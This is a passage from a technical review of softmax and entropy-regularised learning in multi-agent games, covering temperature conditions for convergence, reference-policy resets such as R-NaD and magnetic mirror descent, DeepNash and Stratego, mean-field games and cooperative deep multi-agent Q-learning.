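If all neighbours play the same game, the paper replaces m with the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each connected pair and a 0 elsewhere. This helps in a star, where one central agent has many neighbours and the others have only one. The table gives the resulting conditions for 15 agents in the two games that Hussain and colleagues test, each with three actions. In the Shapley game, an older learning rule called fictitious play is known to cycle. The Sato game is rock-paper-scissors with small payoffs for ties, so it is not quite zero-sum. The paper prints its σ as 0.05, but the correct value is 0.04.

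| Network of 15 agents | Largest eigenvalue | Sufficient τ, Shapley game (σ = 2) | Sufficient τ, Sato game (σ = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Star | 3.74 | 3.74 | 0.07 |
| Fully connected | 14 | 14 | 0.28 |

The temperature that the condition requires stays the same in a ring however many agents join, but rises with each new agent in a fully connected network. The simulations followed this pattern. With 15 agents and 35 starting points, learning in both games settled at a lower temperature in the ring than in the fully connected network. As the number of agents increased, the lowest temperature at which learning settled stayed flat for the ring, rose linearly for the fully connected network and more slowly for the star. The simulated agents used exact expected payoffs for all their actions, so the results do not cover sampling noise.

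Much of the difference between networks comes from the scale of payoffs. An agent with 14 neighbours adds up 14 payoffs, so its total can vary seven times as much as that of an agent with two neighbours, and the same τ has a seventh of the effect. If agents averaged their payoffs over neighbours, as they do in Hu and colleagues' model, the condition would become τ > ½σ for both the ring and the fully connected network. Like the uniqueness condition, this condition depends on the others' total influence on an agent's payoff.

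Hussain and colleagues also propose a way to lower the temperature without losing convergence. A central coordinator finds the agent with the most to gain from deviating, lowers only that agent's temperature, lets all the agents learn again, and stops when the policies no longer settle. They report that this brought the final policies closer to Nash equilibrium in 500 random ring games of 15 agents with two actions each. Because the scheme needs a coordinator, the agents are no longer fully independent.

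### Random games

A few chosen games cannot show how common unstable learning is, so researchers also draw payoffs at random. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) uses payoffs with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation Γ between neighbours' payoffs that ranges from −1 (zero-sum) to 0 (unrelated). It uses a method from statistical physics to average over all such games as the number of actions goes to infinity. This gives a temperature below which the equilibrium cannot be stable. The temperature rises with Γ and with the number of neighbours, but its formula does not include the total number of agents.

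Hussain and Belardinelli drew 50 games with 50 actions per agent at each setting and ran 75,000 updates. Adding agents to a ring did not change the temperature needed for convergence, but adding them to a fully connected network raised it. Learning in the finite games needed somewhat higher temperatures to converge than the theory predicts, and they suggest this is because the test counted slow convergence as non-convergence.

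They also ran the Sato game with 50 agents, and the ring settled at τ ≈ 0.3. If the payoffs for ties were the same as in the 15-agent study, the differential equation would converge at any τ above 0.04. Slow convergence could explain part of this gap, as could the finite step size, which kept the matching-pennies learners circling in the earlier calculation.

Chan and colleagues study games in which every player affects every other, and include games where the players' interests are aligned. They measure the temperature in units of the typical spread between the average payoffs of different actions. With two players, 50 actions and payoffs of variance 1, one unit is about 0.14. For many players, they find that learning reaches a single equilibrium from all starts above approximately

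τ = (1 + c)√(e(p − 1)),

where p is the number of players, c the correlation between two players' payoffs and e ≈ 2.718. With 11 players this is 5.2 units if payoffs are unrelated and 10.4 if they are identical. They read the formula off computed curves and did not prove it.

Below the threshold, the learners' behavior depends on the correlation between their payoffs. Players with aligned interests still converge, but they reach different equilibria from different starting points. Players with unrelated payoffs occasionally cycle, and those with opposed interests often move chaotically. The threshold is therefore where the equilibrium stops being unique in aligned games and where convergence is lost in competitive ones.

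Chan and colleagues tested the aligned games with 2 players (50 actions each), 3 players (12 each) and 5 players (4 each). For each setting, they solved the differential equation in 40 games, from 100 random starts per game. The results broadly matched the theory, except that it overestimated the threshold when payoffs were nearly unrelated. The theory also predicts that in very large games some actions have almost no probability, even compared with an average action. Above the threshold, this affects fewer than 1% of actions.

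### Markov games: conserved volume and chaos

With several states, an agent's policy also affects its own continuation values. Geng and colleagues study this with an actor-critic method, in which the critic learns Q(s,a) for the current policies. The actor multiplies each probability x(a|s) by exp(α[Q(s,a) − τ log x(a|s)]) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the critic learns much faster than the actor, the log-ratios again follow dz/dt = D(z) − τz, with one set of log-ratios for each agent and state.

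The critic leaves out the entropy bonus and computes the next state's value as a softmax-weighted average of its action values, so the rest points are agent quantal response equilibria rather than soft Markov equilibria.

Geng and colleagues' main theorem concerns learning without exploration (τ = 0). It describes how the volume of a set of starting policies, measured in log-ratio coordinates, changes as the agents learn. With one state, the set changes shape but keeps its volume, because no agent's payoff advantages depend on its own policy. With several states, they do depend on it through the continuation values, and the volume can change. Geng and colleagues prove that a weighted volume still stays constant. The weight at each point is det(I − γT), where T contains the transition probabilities between states under the current policies. With K states, the weight always lies between (1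 − γ)^K and (1 + γ)^K, so the unweighted volume can never shrink to zero.

An equilibrium that attracted all nearby policies would shrink such a cloud to a point. Therefore, without exploration, an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability cannot attract all nearby policies. Deterministic equilibria can, because they lie infinitely far away in log-ratio coordinates. A positive temperature τ lowers the cloud's growth rate by τ for each log-ratio. This favours convergence but does not guarantee it, as the three-agent ring shows.

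Geng and colleagues' first example is matching pennies with two states. State A is the usual game, in which agent 1 wants to match, and in state B the roles are reversed. The state changes whenever agent 1 plays heads. Without exploration, the results depend on the discount factor:

- At γ = 0, the agents' policies follow a closed loop in each state.
- At γ = 0.5, the paths are more intricate, but simulated agents stay close to the differential equation.
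- At γ = 0.95, learning is chaotic. Changing the initial probabilities by 0.001 eventually leads to completely different paths, and the simulation separates from the equation.

At τ = 0.1, nearby paths converge at every discount factor tested. With γ = 0.95, agents started from ten random points all spiralled into the even split. A temperature of 0.1 is small compared with the discounted rewards, which can add up to 20. The critic in these simulations learned 100,000 times faster than the actor, so the results give little evidence about agents whose values and policies change at similar speeds.

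### A dilemma in which exploration restores cooperation

The second example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agents' actions also change the state of the environment. In the prosperous state, cooperating reduces an agent's reward by 1 and increases its partner's by 5. The environment stays prosperous if both agents cooperate. If either defects, it moves to a degraded state, where both agents receive zero reward and the environment recovers with probability 0.05 per step. The discount factor is 0.9.

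If both agents cooperate with probability x, the equilibrium condition works out as

τ log(x/(1 − x)) = −1 + 2.483x²/(0.721 − 0.621x²).

The table gives the stable solutions at the four temperatures that Geng and colleagues plot, with each agent's expected discounted reward from the prosperous state.

| τ | Stable probabilities of cooperation | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 or nearly 1 | 0.7 or 40 |
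| 1.5 | nearly 1 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.52 or nearly 1 | 4 or 40 |
| 5.5 | 0.51 | 4 |

At τ = 0.5, about half of all starting policies lead to cooperation and the rest to defection. As the temperature rises, the agents in the defecting equilibrium cooperate more often by chance, which keeps the environment prosperous for longer and makes cooperation more valuable. At τ ≈ 0.89, the defecting equilibrium merges with an unstable one and disappears, and Geng and colleagues find that all starting policies then lead to cooperation. From τ ≈ 1.96, a second stable equilibrium exists in which the agents cooperate only about half the time, and above τ ≈ 4.7 it is the only one.

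This is the opposite of the stag hunt, where raising the temperature moved the hunters to the worse equilibrium. In both games, exploration removes the equilibrium that depends more on the partner's reliability. Here that equilibrium is defection, because cooperation is worthwhile even with a partner who cooperates half the time.

A soft Q-learner would also count future entropy bonuses. In the degraded state its actions have no effect, so it can randomise and receive the full bonus of τ log 2 at every step, while a reliable cooperator receives almost none. For equilibria in which both agents behave alike, including these bonuses leaves the intermediate range nearly unchanged, at about 0.91 to 1.90, but the cooperative equilibrium disappears at τ ≈ 2.7 instead of 4.7. The main finding therefore holds with or without the bonuses, although with them too much exploration becomes harmful at a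 much lower temperature.

### How fast learning converges in zero-sum Markov games

Convergence is of little use if it takes too many updates. The strongest guarantees apply to the last iterate, the policies that agents play at the end of training. Many older results cover only the average of all past policies, which can approach an equilibrium while the agents' current policies keep cycling.

Low temperatures slow learning down. In matching pennies, let η = α/τ be the step size in the log-ratios. Near the even split, convergence is fastest at η ≈ 4τ, where each update multiplies the deviation by about 1 − 2τ². Halving the deviation then takes about 3,500 updates at τ = 0.01 and about a hundred times as many at τ = 0.001.

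Optimistic updates avoid most of this slowdown. An agent first takes a provisional step, assuming the payoffs will be the same as last time. It then computes the payoffs against the others' provisional policies and uses them to redo the step from its original policy. Responding to the opponents' provisional policies counteracts the circling, so η no longer has to shrink with the temperature. In matching pennies with η = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the deviation halves about every 17 updates.

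Ma proves a general rate for an optimistic method in networks of N players with H steps, A actions each and a total payoff of zero. After t updates, the most that any player can gain by deviating is at most

C(t + H + 2)^(2H) (1 − ητ)^(t/2) + τH log A,

where C does not depend on t, and η can be at most 1/(16N²H). The second term is the earlier limit on exploitability at a logit equilibrium, and the first measures how far learning still has to go. Lowering τ reduces the second term but makes the first one fall more slowly. To bring the total below ε, Ma sets τ = ε/(2H log A), and the number of updates then grows like N²H³ log A/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Ma reports a rate of H³/ε for Cen and colleagues' method in two-player games, so a larger network adds a factor of N².

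In Ma's test games, which have five steps, η is 1/720. The exponential factor halves about every 10,000 updates at τ = 0.1 and about every million at τ = 0.001. The polynomial factor (t + 7)^10 delays the guarantee, so at τ = 0.1 the product of the two factors falls below 1 only after about two million updates. In the experiments at that temperature, exploitability levelled off within 200,000. Across six temperatures from 0.5 to 0.001, the number of updates before exploitability levelled off grew roughly in proportion to one over the remaining gap, as the theorem predicts.

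Like Geng and colleagues' critic, Ma's method leaves entropy bonuses out of the continuation values. This keeps the players' values summing to zero at every step, which the convergence proof relies on. The fixed number of steps also matters, because finding stationary equilibria of the discounted version is computationally hard in general with three or more players.

The method assumes that players have much more information than independent learners do. Every player knows the rewards and transition probabilities and sees the others' current policies after each update. Ma leaves learning from sampled rewards and unknown transitions to future work.

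## Reaching Nash by moving the reference policy

A high temperature makes learning stable but leaves the agents far from a Nash equilibrium. Lowering it brings them closer but requires smaller steps and many more updates.

Two common methods get around this trade-off. Annealing keeps the uniform reference policy and lowers τ during training. The other method keeps τ at a value where learning is stable and moves the reference policy. The agents solve the game with a KL penalty, make the solution their new reference, and solve the game again.

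### Resetting the reference in a small game

Suppose the reference is already a Nash equilibrium and the other agents follow it. An agent that also follows it incurs no penalty, while one that deviates incurs a penalty and cannot raise its payoff. The Nash equilibrium is therefore an equilibrium of the penalised game at every temperature, and a reset leaves it unchanged.

Conversely, if a reset leaves every agent's policy unchanged and every action has positive probability, the profile is a Nash equilibrium. An unchanged policy means that π(a) is proportional to π(a) exp(Q(a)/τ), so all actions with positive probability have the same value. When this includes every action, no agent can gain by deviating. An action with probability zero in the reference can never return, so the first reference must give every action some probability.

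In the two-by-two test game, let p and q be the probabilities of row 1 and column 1. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference, the first stage ends at the logit equilibrium, p = 0.489 and q = 0.391. These policies have log-odds of −0.045 and −0.443, and the second stage adds the new payoff differences to them:

- row player: log(p/(1−p)) = −0.045 + (5q − 2)
- column player: log(q/(1−q)) = −0.443 − (5p − 2)

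The solution is p = 0.432 and q = 0.354. The table continues to the fifth stage, always at τ = 1.

| Stage | Row player's first action | Column player's first action | Summed exploitability | KL distance from Nash to the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.0403 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.20 | 0.0160 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.16 | 0.0066 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.10 | 0.0027 |
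| 4 | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.08 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.407 | 0.06 | 0.0005 |

The policies spiral into the Nash equilibrium at 0.4 and 0.4. After five stages they are as hard to exploit as the logit equilibrium at τ = 0.2, because after k stages each log-ratio is the sum of k payoff differences divided by τ, which equals their average divided by τ/k. Later, the resets reduce exploitability more than lowering the temperature to τ/k would. After ten stages exploitability is below 0.01, which would require τ ≈ 0.03 with a uniform reference.

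Near the equilibrium, each stage multiplies the remaining deviation by 1/√(1 + (1.2/τ)²). This factor is 0.64 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 10, so although a very high temperature makes each stage easy to solve, it requires hundreds of stages.

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, prove that the distance always falls in two-player zero-sum games. For a one-step game the proof is short. Let π_k be a player's policy after stage k and Q_k its action values there. The softmax formula gives

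log(π_k(a)/π_{k−1}(a)) = Q_k(a)/τ − constant.

Averaging the left-hand side over π_k gives KL(π_k‖π_{k−1}). Averaging it over the Nash policy π* gives the amount by which KL(π*‖π_k) is smaller than KL(π*‖π_{k−1}). The second average exceeds the first by 1/τ times what the player would gain by switching from π_k to π*. The two players' gains add up to at least zero, because their current payoffs sum to zero and a Nash policy guarantees the row player at least the value v of the game and the column player at least −v. The distance to π*, summed over both players, therefore falls by at least the sum of their KL(π_k‖π_{k−1}) terms, and it can stop falling only when the policies stop changing.

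### SNQ2L: Nash policies as references

Guan and colleagues propose the soft Nash Q²-learning (SNQ2L) algorithm for zero-sum Markov games. They wanted it to require less computation than Minimax-Q, which solves a linear program at every update to find an exact Nash equilibrium of the current Q-values. SNQ2L keeps two Q-functions, a standard one without penalties and a soft one with a KL penalty for each side.

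1. Both agents act with soft policies, which the nested formula computes from the soft Q-function and the current references.
2. After each transition, the algorithm moves the soft Q-value towards the reward plus the discounted nested value of the next state.
3. It also moves the standard Q-value towards the reward plus a discounted value of the next state. This value is usually the average of the standard Q-values under the two soft policies. At set intervals the algorithm uses the exact minimax value instead.
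4. From time to time it solves a linear program in every state to find the Nash policies for the standard Q-values. These become the new references.

During training, the inverse temperature falls towards zero, so τ rises and the soft policies stay increasingly close to their references. This is the opposite of annealing, but it makes sense because the references themselves approach a Nash equilibrium, so a strong pull towards them no longer causes bias. Guan and colleagues' default settings raise τ from 0.05 to 10 over about ten resets, multiplying it by 1.7 each time.

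A schedule adjusts this pace. At each reset, the algorithm compares the values of the old and new references under the current Q-function. If the values nearly agree in enough states, it raises τ and waits longer before the next reset. Otherwise it keeps τ the same and resets sooner, which limits the damage from a bad initial reference.

Rising temperatures also remove the nested formula's flaw of letting one side reply to an action it cannot see. With the Nash policies as references in the test game, the true value is 0.2, and the nested value from the player's side is −0.36 at τ = 1, 0.13 at τ = 10 and 0.19 at τ = 100.

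Guan and colleagues prove convergence to a Nash equilibrium "under certain regularity assumptions" when the game is known. The proof in the main text covers a baseline version that saves no computation, because it recomputes the Nash policies at every iteration. The appendix extends the proof to periodic updates.

SNQ2L was tested on five games: pursuit on 4 × 4, 6 × 6 and 8 × 8 grids, soccer, and a version of rock-paper-scissors that ends when one side wins four rounds in a row. A state counted as solved only if the learned value, and the values after either side switched to a best response, were all close to the exact Nash value. Over ten runs per game, SNQ2L usually solved slightly more states than Minimax-Q in much less computing time. Three faster methods, including the two-agent soft Q-learning of Grau-Moya and colleagues, failed to converge to Nash in all five games.

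Starting from a good reference policy further reduced the time needed to solve most states. Guan and colleagues trained agents on the same pursuit grids with more reliable moves, then averaged the resulting policies with uniform play to make the starting reference. On the 4 × 4 grid, the time to solve 90% of states fell from 1,200 seconds to 600, and on the 8 × 8 grid, the time to solve 80% fell from 7,200 seconds to 3,600. The time to full convergence did not fall.

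### Regularised Nash dynamics

SNQ2L needs a table of joint actions and a linear program for each state, so it cannot handle very large games. Perolat and colleagues instead learn each new reference policy. They study imperfect-information games such as poker, where players do not see everything that has happened. A policy in these games depends on the information state, which is everything the player knows when it has to move.

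Without regularisation, a standard class of learning rules that includes the replicator equation is Poincaré recurrent if the equilibrium gives every action positive probability. This means that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point again and again, so the policies cycle without converging.

Regularised Nash dynamics, or R-NaD, prevents this by changing the rewards. In a one-step game with reference ρ, player i receives

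r_i(a,b) − τ log(π_i(a)/ρ_i(a)) + τ log(π_j(b)/ρ_j(b)),

where a is its own action and b that of its opponent j. The player pays for leaving its own reference and is paid when the opponent leaves its reference, so the rewards still sum to zero. In continuous time, the policies then approach the equilibrium of the modified game at least as fast as e^(−τt), as softmax Q-learning does.

For games with several moves, Perolat and colleagues give two versions. The first divides the penalty at each information state by the probability that chance and the other players allow play to reach it. This keeps the rate e^(−τt) but amplifies noise when agents learn from samples. The second omits the division and applies only to two-player zero-sum games. Its guaranteed rate is slower if some information states are rarely reached.

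They then reset the reference policy repeatedly and prove that, in monotone games, this converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game if all its Nash equilibria give every action positive probability. They conjecture that the positive-probability condition is unnecessary. Monotone games include two-player zero-sum games and networks of pairwise zero-sum games.

The experiments use Leduc poker, a small game with 936 information states, to compare the two ways of removing the bias. With annealing, τ started at 1 and fell exponentially to a target between 1 and 0. The best target, 0.05, gave a summed exploitability of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for an earlier method, neural fictitious self-play. At low targets, learning could diverge. With resets every 75,000 steps and a fixed τ, learning converged even at very high temperatures, so τ needed less careful tuning.

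### DeepNash and Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns an enemy piece's rank only when it fights one of their own. Its game tree has about 10^535 nodes. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program trained by combining R-NaD with a deep network. DeepNash does not search ahead during play.

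The method's first example is matching pennies with τ = 0.2. Both players start from a reference policy that plays heads with probability 0.999, and after the first stage they play heads with probabilities 0.896 and 0.263. With payoffs of 1 and −1, the same equations give 0.472 and 0.386 after the second stage and 0.477 and 0.501 after the third, which is close to an even split.

In Stratego, the learner cannot solve a stage exactly, so it changes the reference after a fixed number of updates. Each of about the first hundred stages lasts 10,000 updates, and each later stage lasts 100,000. Training runs for 7.21 million updates, or about 160 stages, all at τ = 0.2. During the first half of each stage, the rewards blend the old and new references to avoid a sudden jump.

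Because the softmax gives every legal move some probability, DeepNash occasionally blundered, and an opponent could prolong the game with waiting moves until it did. Perolat and colleagues fine-tuned the network with a rule that drops moves with probability below 0.03 and rounds the rest to multiples of 1/32.

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs. On the Gravon games platform in April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players, which placed it third in both the yearly and the all-time rankings. These results do not measure its distance from Nash. Measuring exploitability requires computing a best response to DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues call intractable in Stratego.

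### Magnetic mirror descent

R-NaD adds the penalty to the rewards. Magnetic mirror descent, or MMD, puts it in the policy update instead. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, define the new policy as the one that maximises

E_π[Q] − τ KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t).

The reference ρ is called the magnet. The last term keeps the new policy near the current policy π_t, and η is the step size. The solution is

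π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [π_t(a) ρ(a)^(τη) exp(ηQ(a))]^(1/(1+τη)).

With a uniform magnet and exact payoffs in a one-step game, this update is the softmax Q-learning rule from the previous section with α = τη/(1 + τη). Both rules set the new log-ratios to a weighted average of the old log-ratios and those of the softmax reply.

Sokota and colleagues prove that if both players in a zero-sum game use this update with η ≤ τ/L², the KL distance to the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + τη per update. In a one-step game, L is the largest absolute payoff. If L = 1 and η = τ, the distance at the minimum rate halves about every 70 updates for τ = 0.1 and about every 6,900 for τ = 0.01. The theorem holds for the last iterate, and the fixed magnet may be non-uniform.

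For games with several moves, the guarantee requires the sequence form, in which a player's strategy lists the probabilities of whole sequences of its own moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses behavioural policies, which give action probabilities separately at each information state. Sokota and colleagues have no proof that MMD converges with behavioural policies, but in four small games it converged to the agent quantal response equilibrium.

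The paper also turns the behavioural version of MMD into a Nash solver in both ways, by annealing τ and η with a fixed magnet, and by letting the magnet trail behind the current policy at a constant τ. On the same four games, both performed as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard table-based method for poker-like games. CFR+, an improved version of CFR, did best. In Leduc poker, MMD reached an exploitability of 0.08 in under 1,000 iterations, which the paper compares with about 200,000 for the best table-based result of Perolat and colleagues' 2020 method.

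Later papers describe the theory for these Nash solvers differently. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) states that methods of this kind reach a Nash equilibrium with a slowly moving magnet or an annealed penalty if the strategies are in normal or sequence form. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports no known convergence results for MMD when the magnet changes or the penalty shrinks. Part of the difference is how accurately each stage is solved. The KL argument above works with any algorithm that solves each stage, including MMD in a one-step game if it runs long enough between resets. The argument does not cover a continuously moving magnet or behavioural policies.

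### The 2025 comparison with ordinary policy gradients

In Sokota and colleagues' tests with deep networks, MMD was much harder to exploit than PPO, a general-purpose policy-gradient method. But they tuned MMD's temperature and step size and left PPO at its default settings. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) asked whether PPO would do as well with equal tuning. Like MMD, PPO raises expected value, can include an entropy bonus and limits the size of each update.

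They wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in five two-player zero-sum games with 6 to 27 million information states each: a version of liar's dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see the opponent's moves. They compared seven algorithms:

- MMD, PPO and PPG, a variant of PPO
- R-NaD
- neural fictitious self-play, which trains best responses to an average of past policies
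- PSRO, which adds best responses to a growing population of policies
- ESCHER, a neural version of CFR

For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds, then ran the best five settings with ten new seeds. This came to 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

MMD, PPO and PPG had the lowest exploitability and were about equal. R-NaD and neural fictitious self-play matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO was uncompetitive in most cases and ESCHER in all of them. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking.

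The three leading methods use an entropy bonus rather than a moving reference policy. Rudolph and colleagues centred the bonus's range of values on the setting from the MMD paper, which is larger than usual for single agents. In these games, tuning the amount of regularisation well therefore mattered more than removing its bias. *NashDreamer* points out that MMD with a fixed uniform magnet cannot reach zero exploitability however long it trains. But that limit matters only once the remaining learning error is smaller than the bias. All the algorithms still appeared to be improving at 10 million steps, so R-NaD might gain from longer runs. Rudolph and colleagues also warn that four of their games are similar and that better settings may exist for the methods that did worse.

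*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) presents Ataraxos, a Stratego system trained for a few thousand dollars. Its self-play uses annealing, starting with strong regularisation and large updates and ending with weak regularisation and small ones. Unlike DeepNash, it also searches during play, using a second network that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. *NashPG* (2025) continues the moving-reference approach with a policy-gradient method that iteratively refines its regularisation.

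*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used plain policy-gradient self-play, with rewards only for winning and losing, to train an agent for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder. A policy that averages the network's parameters over recent training consistently played better than the latest network. Like DeepNash's results, these scores measure strength against particular opponents, not exploitability.

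### Outside two-player zero-sum games

The guarantees for SNQ2L and MMD, and all of Rudolph and colleagues' evidence, concern two-player zero-sum games. R-NaD's guarantees extend to monotone games. In other games, resetting the reference can move the policies away from a Nash equilibrium even when each stage is easy to solve.

The reason is that each stage changes the log-ratios z by D/τ, where D is the payoff advantage under the new policies. This is a step of length 1/τ along the replicator equation, with the payoffs taken from the end of the step instead of the beginning. In two-player zero-sum games, solutions of the replicator equation circle an equilibrium that mixes all actions, and using the later payoffs makes the policies spiral inwards instead. In games where the solutions spiral outwards, short steps also spiral outwards.

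This happens in the ring of three agents, where each is rewarded for acting differently from the one before it. At the Nash equilibrium, every agent plays its first action with probability 1/3. Near that point, a reset at τ = 1 multiplies a rotating deviation by about 1.13, so the policies drift away from the equilibrium. At the lower temperature, τ = 0.5, the factor is 0.83 and the policies return to it.

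In a coordination game, the first reference policy can determine which equilibrium the agents reach. When τ is above 1, each stage of the stag hunt has a single solution. If the hunters' first reference gives stag a probability above 0.75, every stage raises that probability and they end at the stag equilibrium. If the first reference is uniform, they end at the hare equilibrium, as they do with annealing.

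### Very large populations

A mean-field game replaces a large population with one representative agent and the distribution of everyone's states. In equilibrium, the agent's policy is optimal given the distribution, and the distribution results from everyone using that policy. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) studies the obvious algorithm, which alternates between computing an optimal policy and the distribution it produces.

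In their simplest example, agents go left or right and receive a penalty proportional to the share of agents on their side. If most go left, the best reply is to go right, so everyone switches sides forever. More generally, they prove that if the algorithm always picks from a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, its update is either constant or discontinuous, so it can be a contraction only if it is constant.

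A softmax policy makes the update continuous, and a high enough temperature makes it a contraction. In the left-right game, the proven condition for a contraction is τ > 1, and in the experiments the iteration converged from τ = 0.7 upwards. The general condition includes the squared ratio of the largest to the smallest probability in the reference policy. For a reference of (0.9, 0.1), this raises the temperature required for the guarantee by a factor of 81. The proof is looser than necessary here, because the usual limit on how much a softmax reply can change does not depend on the reference.

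In an epidemic game called SIS, the lowest average exploitability reached with a uniform reference policy was about 0.281. At lower temperatures the iteration fell into a cycle. Fictitious play, which averages over past policies and distributions, solved the left-right game but not SIS or rock-paper-scissors. In those two games, it worked better when combined with regularisation.

Cui and Koeppl then moved the reference policy, a method they call prior descent. Every 100 iterations, they made the latest policy the new reference and raised the temperature by a constant factor. As in SNQ2L, the temperature rises because a better reference is harder to improve on and worth staying close to. Prior descent with this rising temperature lowered the exploitability in SIS to about 0.068. With a constant temperature, it found the exact equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors and the left-right game but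 had not converged in SIS after at least 1,000 iterations.

In the largest test, a taxi game, the uniform policy was a poor reference. Its exploitability was about 35 because most states require a specific action. No fixed temperature gave both convergence and good play, and the learned policy kept switching between two modes. Prior descent might have helped, but each outer step would have required solving many deep reinforcement learning problems, and that experiment was left for later.

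## Experiments with deep networks in cooperative tasks

Agents that share a reward can still settle on a suboptimal joint action. A common cause is relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent averages over its partners' exploratory actions. The agent then tends to prefer an action that does tolerably well whatever its partners do over the action that does best when they choose the matching actions.

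### A safe action against the best joint action

Chen, Huang and Schneider (2024), in *Soft-QMIX*, use a standard test case in which two agents share these payoffs:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The agents do best when both choose A. But against a partner who picks all three actions equally often, A yields an average reward of −5.33, while B and C yield −4. A becomes the better choice only when the partner plays it with probability above 0.375.

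Agents that use the averaged backup therefore move away from A as soon as they start learning from uniform play. A logit equilibrium near A exists only below τ ≈ 6.75. When the temperature is lowered slowly from uniform play, agents choose A only 14% of the time by that point, and further cooling leads them to split evenly between B and C, with a reward of 0. Starting at a low temperature doesn't help, because an agent's first response to a uniform partner already favours B and C.

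The joint backup keeps the nine pairs of actions separate. At τ = 1, the pair AA contributes exp(8) = 2,981 to the sum, the four pairs made of B and C contribute 4 in total, and the mismatches contribute almost nothing. The joint softmax therefore gives AA a probability of 0.999. Each agent can then play its part of AA, because the table has a single best pair. In the matching game, two pairs tie, so agents that choose separately may play parts of different pairs.

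### Searching joint actions at a high temperature

Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018), in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, applied the joint backup to continuous actions and compared it with MADDPG, which also trains a central network to value joint actions. Each MADDPG agent adjusts its own action to raise that value, but takes its partners' actions from stored past play. Wei and colleagues argue that this also averages over partners' actions, so learning joint values does not protect the agents from relative overgeneralisation.

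In their method, a central network learns the joint Q-function with the soft backup, integrating over joint actions instead of summing. Each agent learns a policy over the whole joint action from its own observation, but carries out only its own part. Another network learns to draw approximate samples from the softmax, as in the single-agent method of Haarnoja and colleagues. The temperature starts high so that the agents explore widely, then falls quickly so that they commit to one joint action.

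The test game has one state and two agents, each of which picks a number. The reward is the larger of two hills:

- f₁ = −0.8(d₁/3)²
- f₂ = 10 − d₂²

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the pair of numbers to the two peaks. The lower peak is wide and has a maximum reward of 0, and the higher one is narrow and has a maximum reward of 10. The printed coefficients place both peaks at the same point, which must be a misprint, since the text describes two separate optima with the lower one at (−5, −5). If the higher one is at (5, 5), the reward falls from 0 to about −8.9 when one agent moves from −5 to 5 and the other stays at −5.

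Wei and colleagues ran each method 50 times, with 150 epochs of 100 steps in each run. They kept the temperature τ at 1 for the first 100 epochs, then lowered it to 0.001 over the next 15. Multiagent Soft Q-learning reached the higher peak in 72% of runs, and MADDPG never did.

Cooling matters because the joint softmax favors the wide hill at high temperatures and the narrow, higher one at low temperatures. Rewards were multiplied by 0.1, so τ = 1 corresponds to a temperature of 10 in the original game. Near its peak, the wide hill covers 11.25 times the area of the narrow one. If we ignore the limits on the actions, the wide hill holds most of the probability until exp(10/τ) exceeds 11.25, with τ measured on the original scale. This happens below τ ≈ 4.1, or 0.41 with the scaled rewards. At the final temperature, the exact joint softmax puts almost all the probability on the higher peak.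 The target was therefore correct, and 28% of runs failed because the networks did not follow it.

The two methods differ both in whether agents plan a whole joint action and in how widely they explore, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the result. Wen and colleagues later tested a soft Q-learning baseline with a joint value in a game with the same two peak heights, and it reached the higher peak only occasionally. Wei and colleagues point out that the joint action gains dimensions with every added agent, which makes their method hard to scale.

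### A softmax over a small set of joint actions

If each of n agents has K discrete actions, there are K^n joint actions. Many methods avoid listing them by computing the joint value from one value per agent. The best-known is QMIX, which feeds the agents' individual values into a network with non-negative weights. Raising one agent's value therefore never lowers the joint value, so when each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the resulting joint action maximizes the learned joint value.

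Pan, Rashid and colleagues found in *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* that QMIX can badly overestimate values. The upward bias of the hard maximum grows with the number of joint actions, which is K^n for n agents with K actions each. If the value estimates are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, each has a mean of 0.5, but their expected maximum is K^n/(K^n + 1), or 0.992 for three agents with five actions each. In a simulated task where three predators chase a faster prey, QMIX's value estimates grew without limit and its performance collapsed.

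The RES method changes the backup in two ways. It adds a penalty when the joint value differs from the discounted reward the agents received, and it replaces the hard maximum with a softmax average over a small set of joint actions. This set contains the greedy joint action and every joint action that differs from it in one agent's choice. For ten agents with five actions each, the set has 41 joint actions, out of about 9.8 million possible ones.

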